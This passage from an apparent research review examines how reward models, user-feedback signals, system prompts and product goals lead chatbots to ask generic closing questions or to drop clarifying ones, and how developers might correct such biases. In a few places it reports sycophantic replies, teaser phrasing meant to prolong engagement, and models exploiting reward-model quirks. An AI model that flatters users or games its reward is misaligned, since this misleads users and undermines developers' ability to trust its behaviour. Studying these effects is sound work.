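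The text gives no average number of questions per reply, but it prints replies from both models to the same four conversations. The four replies from the model trained on reward alone contain eight question marks, and the four from the penalised model contain five. Two of the first model's replies also end with a broad invitation. One of these, to a patient who says that praying is all they can do about stress, ends with a question about whether there is anything else they want to talk about. The penalised model's reply to the same patient includes a question about what they think about when they pray. These examples illustrate the difference but don't measure it, because the researchers chose them.

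The experiment is good evidence that training on a preference reward model can spread a verbal habit, since the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The evidence about closing invitations is weaker. Stacked questions are often about the patient's own story, and those aren't closing invitations. The generic wrap-up question wasn't among the 20 habits. The inspector flagged it in a separate run, in which the model held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The paper gives no figure for how common it became. The inspector's instructions also named stacked questions and "formulaic openers and closers" as typical faults, which made it more likely to report them.

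That separate run also tests a possible safeguard. Its reward model was given the earlier replies in the conversation, so it could in principle score a repeated line lower. MindEval scores still rose and then fell as before, while the reward scores kept climbing.

### Training on users' own signals

Companies can also train on what users do, without asking raters to compare replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with "Love" reactions, the hearts users can leave on its chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in live use, with at least a million prompts for each version.

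| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Follow-up questions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | About half the baseline |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | About half the baseline |

The training did produce a stock closing phrase, but it was a goodbye rather than a check-in, offer or question. Users often left a heart as they finished a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Users were probably responding more to a pleasant chat than to the word itself, but a reward model can't easily separate the two. In one example, a user types gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version repeatedly says goodbye.

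The last column is the most direct measurement of closing invitations in any of these runs. The researchers' example of a follow-up question at the end of a reply is the generic "How can I help you further?" Training on hearts made such questions about half as common. The effect on closing lines therefore depends on the training signal, and a signal that users tend to give when they are leaving favours replies that don't invite them to continue.

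These figures also provide a rough check on the amplification formula. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of "bye" rose by a factor of about 2.8. Tripling the weight should triple d/b, so the formula predicts that the odds would rise by a factor of 2.8 cubed, or about 22, which would put "bye" in roughly 14% of replies. It appeared in only 2.8%. The researchers trained the three objectives on separate sets of prompts, and "bye" suits few conversations, so the formula's assumptions don't hold well here. Still, the gap is a reason to use the formula to predict the direction of a change and not its size.

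Chai, an app for talking to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used a signal that should favour the opposite kind of ending. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on whether people kept replying. They left the chatbot unchanged and used the reward models to choose among several candidate replies, usually four, a method called best-of-n sampling. This made conversations up to 70% longer than without a reward model.

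This signal might well favour closing questions, since they are an obvious way to get another message. But the paper doesn't examine them, and a cliffhanger or a provocative remark could work just as well.

A 30-day test showed that longer conversations are a poor stand-in for satisfaction. A reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue increased average conversation length by 23.6% and the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new version, increased length by only 3.6% but the share still active by 24.7%. If closing invitations keep people typing, a company that measures success by conversation length could count them as an improvement even if they did nothing to bring users back.

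### Preference training can also reduce questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found that preference training made models ask fewer follow-up questions. They took conversations between people, such as emotional support chats, and had language models write the supporter's next message at each point. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. In their terms, a clarification checks what the other person meant, and a follow-up asks for more about something they said.

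Human supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8%. Humans asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did. To find out where the gap came from, the researchers compared open models before and after preference training.

| Model | Follow-ups before | Follow-ups after | Clarifications before | Clarifications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
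| Mistral 7B, DPO | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama 7B, DPO | 15.2% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama 7B, reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 12.1% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Follow-ups fell in all three cases, though the margins of error for the Mistral figures overlap. Clarifications were so rare throughout that the table shows no clear trend. But as DPO went on, the Mistral model agreed less with human supporters about when to ask either kind of question. The study is therefore stronger evidence that preference training reduces follow-up questions than that it reduces clarifying ones.

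The preference data may be part of the explanation. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset behind the Mistral run, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question would beat one without about 42% of the time. That win rate implies a score gap of about −0.34, so under the amplification formula questions would become rarer. With b = 0.1, a habit that started at 20% of replies would fall below 1%.

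That count covers any question anywhere in a reply, including closing invitations, so it is evidence against the idea that preference data in general favour them. But it doesn't separate questions asked after a full answer from questions asked in place of one. The Llama models' preference data included HH-RLHF, where generic closing questions won more often, but any preference the models learned from it didn't stop follow-up questions from becoming rarer overall.

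### How clarifying questions could fall while closing invitations rise

The two trends are compatible because a reward model can score the two kinds of question differently. Suppose it subtracts 0.34 from a reply's score for asking "Runny or firm?" before giving a cooking time, and adds 0.16 for asking "Anything else?" after a complete answer. If each question initially appeared in 20% of replies, training with b = 0.1 would cut the clarifying question to about 1% and raise the closing question to 55%. The assistant would ask more questions in total but fewer that could improve its answer.

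The trend away from clarifying questions might even contribute to the trend towards closing offers. An assistant that has learned not to ask whether the user wants a runny or firm yolk has to guess. If it gives the time for a runny yolk, it can then offer to list the times for medium and hard ones. This offer partly replaces the clarifying question, but it comes only after the user has read an answer that may not suit them. A rater who wanted a runny yolk would see a direct answer and a considerate offer, and would have no reason to object to the guess.

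No published study appears to have tracked both kinds of question throughout training. Shaikh and colleagues counted a question as a follow-up only if it asked for more about something the other person said, so "Anything else?" could have become more common without affecting their figures. Han and colleagues did count questions at the end of replies, but they trained on hearts, which reward a goodbye.

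## Closing invitations in deployed assistants

In public chat logs, assistants ask many questions that do little except keep the conversation going, and OpenAI has twice announced that it was cutting back on such lines. Neither the logs nor the announcements show that raters' preferences caused these endings. Example replies used in training, hidden instructions and business goals could also produce them.

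### The questions in public chat logs

The human study in *What Makes a Question Curious?* is part of a larger project that also sorted the questions assistants ask in real conversations. The researchers used three sets of chat logs: WildChat (people using ChatGPT), LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations with many models) and ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share). For comparison, they added OASST1, in which people wrote the assistant's replies.

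A program first picked out sentences with a question mark or a phrase such as "would you". GPT-5 mini then checked each one in context and removed those that weren't really asking the user something, such as quiz items and lines of fictional dialogue. It then labelled the rest.

| Label | Example | Closest kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Context request | "What topic should this be about?" | Clarifying question |
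| Clarification repair | "What do you mean by X?" | Clarifying question |
| Task management | "What format should I use?" | Usually a clarifying question |
| Engagement maintenance | "Would you like me to continue?" | Closing offer or generic closing question |
| Curiosity-oriented (six types) | "What assumptions are you making?" | Topical follow-up question |

Two more labels cover questions that pry into private matters or push the user towards an answer.

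| Dataset | Possible questions | Real questions to the user | Curiosity-oriented | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 (written by people) | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |

The researchers' headline figure is that 17–28% of questions are curiosity-oriented, but their detailed counts give 17–26%. Those percentages include text that GPT-5 mini discarded, and as a share of real questions the range is 21–39%. Most of the assistants' questions therefore had some other purpose. In WildChat, context requests and engagement maintenance were among the largest other categories. The researchers give no figure for either in their text, so we know only that engagement maintenance made up some part of the remaining 61%.

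The mix also depended on the subject. In WildChat, 69.5% of the questions that followed a user's argument or reasoning were curiosity-oriented, and the share was lower when the user had specified a task. Closing offers seem most natural after a finished task, so the average across all subjects may understate how common generic questions are at that point.

### What the counts leave out

Engagement maintenance is the closest label to a closing invitation, but the two don't match exactly. The program looked for questions, so it could easily miss offers phrased as statements. GPT-5 mini may also have labelled some closing offers as task management, because its instructions gave "Do you want this as bullets or a table?" as an example of that label, and an offer such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" is very similar.

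The labels also don't record where in the reply a question appears or whether the assistant had finished the task. Some of the "Would you like me to continue?" questions may have followed an answer too long for one message, in which case the user did have to choose whether to continue.

Three people checked a sample of 260 questions. They agreed with GPT-5 mini 87% of the time on whether a question was real and 92% of the time on whether it was curiosity-oriented. But they sorted only the curiosity-oriented questions into finer types, so this check didn't measure how reliable the engagement-maintenance label is.

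The counts describe the mix of questions, not how often assistants ask them. If the researchers searched all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, they found about 16 real questions per 100 conversations, and fewer per 100 replies, since many conversations contain several replies. At that rate, assistants don't appear to end every message with a question. However, these logs cover models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are all much older than the models in OpenAI's announcements about closing lines.

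The standard Gemini model in Google's health study is newer, and its first replies also contained few questions, but that count doesn't separate closing invitations from other questions.

### What users do after a question

Unlike pairwise comparisons, logs include the user's next message. The researchers matched curiosity-oriented questions with other questions from the same family of models on the same broad topic. After adjusting for differences such as the length of the user's previous message, they found that users wrote about 11 more words after a curiosity-oriented question in WildChat, six more in LMSYS-Chat-1M and three more in ShareGPT.

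This is unsurprising, since a question like "What format should I use?" needs only a word or two in reply. The matching was also imperfect. In WildChat, assistant replies containing a curiosity-oriented question were considerably longer than those without one, so the users may already have been having a different sort of conversation. A separate analysis followed users for five more messages and found no clear difference in how much curiosity they showed.

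The comparison doesn't include how many users accepted an offer, although a researcher could count them from the logs. For "Would you like me to list the times for medium and hard yolks?", counting the users who said yes, said no or ignored the question would give a rough value for q, the chance of acceptance in the option-value formula.

Acceptance alone wouldn't prove that an offer was useful, because a user may say yes to something the assistant should have included in its first answer. A low acceptance rate would be more informative, since an offer that almost everybody ignores is probably clutter.

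### What OpenAI has announced

The table lists changes to ChatGPT that OpenAI has described. The first five come from its *Model Release Notes*, and the last comes from *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a new default model.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | Made "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes" |
| 29 April 2025 | GPT-4o | Latest update reverted because of "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)" |
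| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational default personality, through a new system prompt |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better "follow-up tone" and less teaser-style phrasing |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "Fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" |

The first two rows are weak evidence about closing offers. A "more proactive" assistant might make more of them, but OpenAI gave no example of what it meant by the phrase, and when it withdrew the assistant's latest update four days later, the fault it named was excessive agreement. Reverting the update also undid all its changes together, so even if closing offers became rarer afterwards, that wouldn't show that they were connected to the sycophancy. The episode is better evidence that a company can release a change to an assistant's manner,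 believing it to be an improvement, and find within days that it isn't.

In describing its March 2026 changes, OpenAI gave two examples of teaser-style phrasing besides "If you want…": "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". These are worse than an ordinary closing offer because they withhold what the user needs to know to decide whether to accept. An offer to list the times for medium and hard yolks tells the user what they would get, but "There's one mistake that ruins most boiled eggs. Want to know what it is?" does not. It also suggests that the assistant has left something important out of its answer.

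Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI had said that it was reducing "unnecessary dead ends". The phrase could just as easily refer to needless refusals as to replies that ended without a follow-up. If it included those replies, trying to fix them could have encouraged teasers, but OpenAI didn't connect the two changes.

The May announcement is the plainest statement that ChatGPT had been asking too many questions. Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that the reduction in questions applied to casual requests for advice, but participants in *What Makes a Question Curious?* seemed more open to questions when a user wanted advice. The two are compatible if the questions OpenAI removed were mostly generic.

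It's hard to tell how large the change was. OpenAI reported that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts, but gave no figure for follow-up questions. The announcement includes four sample replies, two from each model, and none ends with a closing invitation. Paid users could keep the older model for three months, so outsiders could run the same prompts through both models and count the follow-up questions.

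OpenAI announced no further cut in follow-up questions between then and the end of November 2026, although it replaced the default models in August and October. In October it also began testing another way to suggest a next step in Codex, its coding assistant. After Codex replies, a suggested next message may appear in the user's message box, and the user can press Tab to accept it, then edit it before sending. This serves much the same purpose as a closing offer without lengthening the reply, and it should make acceptance easy to measure.

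All these statements come from OpenAI. They show that the company saw a problem worth fixing in its own products, but not how common closing invitations are in other assistants.

### Why the endings don't reveal their cause

Suppose we know for certain that an assistant ends most of its replies with an offer. How much should that increase our confidence that raters' preferences are responsible? For two possible causes, A and B, the answer is:

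odds of A over B after seeing the habit = odds before × P(habit if A) / P(habit if B)

If rater preference and example replies would each produce the habit 80% of the time, the ratio of those probabilities is 1. Seeing the habit then makes both causes more likely but doesn't change the odds between them. Both could also be at work.

Example replies, also called demonstration data, are a serious alternative to rater preference as an explanation. The people who wrote OASST1's assistant replies asked almost the same mix of questions as the models in ShareGPT: 28% of the questions in OASST1 were curiosity-oriented, compared with 29% in ShareGPT. A model that only imitated those people could therefore end up with a similar mix before any rater compared two replies. However, the writers may have been copying chatbots they had used, in which case the chatbots would have shaped the example replies.

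A model can ask mostly generic questions without any preference training of its own. Vicuna-13B's developers trained it on ShareGPT conversations without preference training, while Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback for Llama 2 13B Chat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, curiosity-oriented questions made up 21.8% of Vicuna's questions and 22.9% of Llama's. Vicuna may still have inherited some effects of ChatGPT's preference training through the ShareGPT conversations. *What Makes a Question Curious?* warns against ranking models by these percentages, because different people used the models for different things. The percentages also don't measure how often each model asked questions.

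A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, can change the habit of closing with an invitation without any training. In a pilot for *What Makes a Question Curious?*, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini the same 80 user messages under three different instructions.

| Instruction | Replies with any question | Curiosity-oriented | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
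| Ask if needed | 96.2% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Ask curiosity-oriented questions | 97.5% | 83.8% | 11.2% |

The share of replies with a question rose from 7.5% to more than 96% without any change to the model. The researchers had chosen messages where a question seemed likely to help, so the increase would probably be smaller for messages where a question was less useful. Someone who saw only the replies could easily have concluded that training had caused the increase. OpenAI's January 2026 update shows that companies also use this method in their products.

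Written targets for model behaviour may also influence closing invitations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains and evaluates models against it, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. One of its general principles, "Maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users", could by itself justify either adding an offer or leaving it out. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance against language that could encourage emotional reliance on the assistant. This might discourage some invitations in conversations with a lonely user, but it hardly applies to "Anything else?" after a cooking question.

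Product goals are harder to isolate because they work through the other causes. A company that wants longer conversations could write more offers into its example replies, ask for them in the system prompt, or tell raters to reward them. It could also do none of these and release whichever version of the model did best in a trial with users. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it said that experiments and feedback had shown that users tended to prefer the new version, and that it was still working out how to measure and describe such differences in behaviour. If the preferred version happened to make more closing offers, releasing it would have made them more common even if no reward model had favoured them.

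Knowing how a company fixed the habit wouldn't show where it came from either. OpenAI could have reduced "If you want…" with one sentence in a system prompt even if the phrase came from preference training, or with preference training even if it came from the example replies.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The developer of an assistant could learn a good deal from saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from before and after preference training. It would give both checkpoints the same prompts, with and without the system prompt, and count the replies that end with a closing invitation. These results are invented:

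| Checkpoint | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 20% | 30% |
| After preference training | 45% | 60% |

In this example, a fifth of the assistant's replies already ended with an invitation before preference training began. The developer could then check how many of the example replies end the same way. If about 20% do, imitation is a good explanation for that part of the habit.

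Preference training multiplies the odds of a closing invitation by about 3.3 without the system prompt and 3.5 with it. The system prompt multiplies them by about 1.7 before preference training and 1.8 after. All three causes contribute here, but counting closing invitations in the finished product would give only the overall rate of 60%. Testing all four combinations matters because a system prompt might have no effect on one checkpoint and a large effect on the other.

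The developer could also compare the rise with the reward model's scores. Under the amplification formula, with the drift weight b at 0.1, multiplying the odds by 3.3 would require a score advantage of about 0.12 for the closing line. If adding the line to finished replies raises their scores by roughly that much, the reward model is a plausible cause. If adding it doesn't change the scores, the cause is probably something else in that stage of training, such as a separate reward for following written guidelines. Because the formula is rough, a close match would be weak evidence, but a complete mismatch would be informative.

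This test needs about 1,100 replies from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. The count of closing invitations should include offers phrased as statements.

Outside researchers can compare open models before and after preference training if the developers publish the intermediate checkpoints. Shaikh and colleagues used this comparison to show that preference training reduced follow-up questions, and a similar study of closing invitations would mainly need new labels. For commercial assistants, outsiders usually can't get the earlier checkpoint, but they may be able to test the effect of the system prompt. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant both in ChatGPT and through its API, the service that developers use to build their own products. Researchers could switch off saved memories and other product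 features in ChatGPT, then run the same prompts in both. If ChatGPT produced far more closing offers, its system prompt would be an obvious possible cause.

None of these comparisons can rule out product goals as an explanation, because product goals affect which examples, instructions and checkpoints a company chooses. To rule them out, researchers would need the company's records of its user trials, including the versions it rejected and the measures it used to choose between them.

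## Ways to correct the preference

Developers can correct a reward model's unwanted preferences by retraining it, editing it, subtracting a penalty from its scores, or collecting better judgements before training it. Each method has had some success with other features, mostly length and style, but no published study appears to have tried any of them on closing invitations. The main risk is overcorrection. A method that removes "Anything else?" could easily remove useful questions too, or change other behaviour that the developer isn't measuring.

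### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs in which a reply with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the training data of the four reward models they had tested for pairs in which neither reply had the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected reply to add the feature, and the chosen reply stayed the same. They mixed these new pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further on the combined data.

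For a generic closing question, a new pair could look like this:

| | Original pair | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply | "Six minutes from when the water boils, then straight into cold water." | The same |
| Rejected reply | "Boil it until it seems done." | "Boil it until it seems done. Anything else?" |

Nobody needs to judge the new pair, because a stock question is very unlikely to make the worse answer the better one. But training on the pair does little to change how the reward model scores the question. Suppose the model scores the good answer 2 points above the bad one and adds 0.16 for "Anything else?" It already assigns a probability of 0.86 to the correct ranking of the new pair, so there is little to correct. Training on a pair in which the good answer beats the same answer plus "Anything else?" would have about four times the effect, but labelling the pair that way would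 assume that the question makes the answer worse, which nobody has shown.

The number of new pairs matters too. In 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs, there are about 900 in which only one reply asks a generic closing question, and raters chose that reply in about 486 of them. Adding 72 pairs in which the reply with the question is rejected would make the two outcomes equally common. Adding 1,000 instead would cut the share in which it is chosen to 26%, and the reward model could learn to penalise the question.

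After Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic replies less often, so training against these features moved the models further from people's preferences. The same could happen with closing questions, so a developer should find out how people judge them before training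 against them.

### Editing a finished reward model

Editing a reward model takes less compute than retraining it. The model turns each prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final layer called the reward head turns that list into a score. Researchers have edited the hidden state, individual neurons and the reward head.

Fein and colleagues edit the hidden state. They average the hidden states of replies that have a feature, subtract the average for replies that don't, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p that tracks the feature. They then remove that direction from the hidden state h of every new reply:

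edited h = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h is how far h extends along p. If two versions of the egg answer differed only along p, they would now get the same score.

In the maths test, the method narrowed the gap between padded and concise solutions, whichever a reward model had favoured. The models remained about as good as before at recognising concise correct answers. The method also reduced the penalty for hedged answers and a bias towards answers in certain positions. It worked less well on sycophancy and on the preference for particular language models' writing styles, which a single direction doesn't seem to capture.

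"Anything else?" might be one of the easier cases for this method because it is a fixed phrase at the end of the reply, where the method uses the hidden state. But the direction the method finds could represent questions in general, so a developer would need to check that the edit doesn't also change the score of a question like "Runny or firm?"

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a method that finds neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks a feature and holds them at their median values. This affects fewer than 2% of the neurons. The researchers targeted length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. RewardBench accuracy rose by less than 0.2 percentage points for both reward models they edited. The benefit was clearer when they used the edited models to label preferences and trained chat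 models on those labels with DPO. Length-adjusted win rates were 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than with the unedited reward models in all four combinations of reward model and chat model.

In one example from this work, the original Gemma 2 model answers a question about who Larry Page is and ends by inviting the user to ask for more about his life or work. After DPO, the reply no longer includes this offer, whether the labels came from the edited reward model or the unedited one. The edit therefore can't be the reason for the change, and one reply is little evidence of a general trend.

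*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the reward head, with edits chosen separately for each new dataset. The method first prepares one edit for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. This doesn't require data on which replies people preferred.

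Combining several edits raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged over five reward models. The 18-point gain came on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with preference, and it only raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is about chance.

Liu and colleagues also trained chat models against the original and edited versions of one reward model. Qwen3-4B averaged 274 words per reply before training, 331 after training with the original reward model, and 285 with the edited one. A judge model rated the quality of replies slightly higher with the edited reward model (4.53 out of 10) than with the original (4.29). With Llama 3.2 3B, the edit reduced the average from 318 words to 291 and left quality about the same. So these edits can still work when a chat model is trained against the edited reward model, at least for length.

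Choosing edits separately for each dataset could suit closing questions, since they were associated with winning in HH-RLHF and with losing on Chatbot Arena. But the method can choose only from attributes its developers prepared, which didn't include closing questions.

### Penalising a feature during training

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a fixed amount from a reply's score whenever it ends with an invitation. Baldo and colleagues used such penalties in their counselling experiment, which made the listed habits rarer. The main objection is that the chat model may change something else in response to a penalty.

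Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with length. They trained a small Llama chat model on the following score:

training score = reward model's score − k × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried k = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Baseline | Unchanged |
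| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened replies as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias redirects training towards another feature that raises the score.

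The accuracy loss is large, but the rise in confidence may have a more direct cause. Phrases like "I'm not sure, but" use tokens, so a length penalty discourages hedging, as the researchers note. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who checked only reply length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm. The experiment used one small chat model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be very different with other models.

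A correlation between two features also doesn't guarantee that a penalty on one will increase the other. In a separate set of 14,375 replies from eight models, Lamparth and colleagues found that replies siding with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Their training runs with a length penalty, which favours shorter replies, still showed no clear change in sycophancy.

The neuron-editing study gives a weaker hint that correcting for length can lead a model to use more exclamation marks instead. With one reward model, Gemma 2 averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per reply after ordinary DPO, but 0.66 and 0.62 with two existing length corrections. With the other reward model, neither correction raised the average.

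A penalty on closing invitations could have similar side effects. If it detected only question marks, the assistant could switch to "Let me know if you'd like the other times." If it covered every invitation, the assistant could switch to "Hope this helps!", which at least one reward model scores higher after Python answers. A developer would need to count these replacements as well as the penalised endings.

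### Could length penalties change closing lines?

Nobody appears to have tested this, so the following is conjecture. The strongest penalty in the Llama experiment subtracts 0.08 points per token. A reply would lose 0.24 points for "Anything else?", which is about three tokens, and 1.2 points for the 13-word offer to list other egg times, which is about 15. If each line added 0.16 to the reward model's score, the penalty would outweigh the gain in both cases, and training should make both lines rarer.

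At half that strength, the penalty would be 0.12 for "Anything else?", which would still be worth adding, but 0.6 for the offer. A moderate length penalty could therefore remove specific offers and leave the generic question, even though a specific offer is more likely to be useful.

A length penalty could also encourage offers, because offering material takes fewer tokens than providing it. If the list of egg times takes 60 tokens, the strongest penalty deducts 4.8 points for the list and 1.2 for the offer. Training will then favour the offer unless the reward model scores the reply with the list at least 3.6 points higher, and the user will have to ask again to get the list. Researchers with saved replies from a length-penalty experiment could check both ideas by counting the closing lines.

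### Why a fixed test can miss the damage

Researchers often test a correction on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always tell a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every reply. The result of training depends on the starting chat model as well as the reward model. In their proof, they construct four starting models that have identical results on the fixed test but each have a different outcome after training.

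If the corrected reward model penalises offers, for example, an assistant that already ends 20% of its replies with "Hope this helps!" could easily use the phrase more, whereas one that never uses it would have little opportunity to learn it. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of replies would give the same result in both cases.

The researchers also retested a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for testing chat models, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter replies after the adjustment, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. When the researchers used the adjusted scores to choose among several answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward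 model.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to confirm that a correction worked without side effects. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two that Lamparth's team retested. In twelve others, quality improved in the trained model's own replies, but the researchers didn't measure enough other features to rule out side effects.

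To test a correction, they recommend running training, or best-of-n sampling, with both the original and the corrected reward model and comparing the replies. They suggest tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. For a correction aimed at closing invitations, it would make sense to also track sign-offs, clarifying questions and unfinished tasks.

### Judging a reply by what follows

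All these corrections require someone to decide in advance that a feature is bad. The double-turn method of Zhang and colleagues avoids this, at least for clarifying questions, by basing the judgement on the next part of the conversation.

Each simulated user represents one acceptable answer that people had given to a question. The chat model writes six clarifying questions, and another version of it writes a direct answer. Each candidate reply's score is the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected.

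Suppose four people ask how long to boil an egg. Three want a runny yolk and one wants a firm yolk. Answering "Six minutes" satisfies three of them and scores 0.75. Asking "Runny or firm?" and then giving each person the right time satisfies all four and scores 1, so the question wins. If all four wanted a runny yolk, both replies would score 1, and the direct answer would win because ties go to the direct answer.

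The table compares models that answer directly with models trained to ask questions. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Base model | Direct answers | Questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | Questions ranked by the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.4 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.4 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking clarifying questions by the final answer they led to worked best with all three base models. But some of the gain may come from the simulated users, who knew which answer they were supposed to want. The researchers discarded user replies that contained that answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on user questions with only one accepted answer, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct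 answers in general, but hints could produce the same result.

The experiments also used one model to ask the question and another to give the final answer. When a single model did both, Llama 2 scored 28.7, hardly better than the 28.3 from the ordinary reward model.

The models in the table's last two columns always asked a question. Another version of Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, and it did so 56% of the time. Its choices agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would be enough, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4%. There is therefore stronger evidence that the method teaches a model what to ask than when to ask.

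### Putting a value on a closing offer

A developer could use the same procedure for closing offers. Each real or simulated user would have an initial request and perhaps a further need. The user would see a plain answer, the same answer with an offer, or an answer that already includes the extra material. They could then accept the offer, decline it, or type something else, and would rate the conversation after the assistant's next reply.

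Replies with an offer need to be compared with the plain answer, because some users who accept an offer would have asked for the same thing anyway. Suppose 100 users see the offer to list other egg times and 15 accept. Five of them would have asked without the offer, and four turn out not to need the list, so only six benefit from the offer. Give each useful list 1 point, and subtract 0.05 points for each user who has to read the offer. A developer who treated every acceptance as a benefit would value the offer at 15 − 5 = 10 points, but its real value is 6 − 5 = 1 point. The work of producing and reading the four unwanted lists could easily cancel that out.

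The third version of the answer tests whether the assistant should have included the list from the start. If so, the best correction is a more complete answer.

The rule for ties would need to change. If a harmless "Anything else?" made no difference to the conversation, the rule would make the reply with the question lose to an otherwise identical reply every time. As with the planted bold text, the reward model could learn a strong preference from these labels and heavily penalise the question. Recording these results as ties would avoid the problem.

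Simulated users may also accept offers more readily than real ones, especially if the language model playing the user tends to be agreeable. Developers could compare the simulated acceptance rate with the rate in real conversations before using it for training.

### The cost of a blanket penalty

A penalty on every reply that ends with a question would affect clarifying questions as well as closing invitations. The amplification formula roughly estimates the effect. In the earlier example, the reward model adds 0.16 for "Anything else?" and subtracts 0.34 for "Runny or firm?" Each question again initially appears in 20% of replies, b is 0.1, and a penalty c multiplies the odds of each question by exp(−c/b).

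| Penalty | Replies with "Anything else?" | Replies with "Runny or firm?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 0.08 | 36% | 0.4% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Less than 0.01% |

A penalty of 0.16 cancels the bonus for "Anything else?", so the question stays at its original rate. The same penalty also removes about four-fifths of the few clarifying questions that remain. A penalty of 0.5 nearly eliminates both. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, since the formula overestimated the spread of "bye" in Meta's experiment, but a penalty that treats both kinds of question alike will discourage both.

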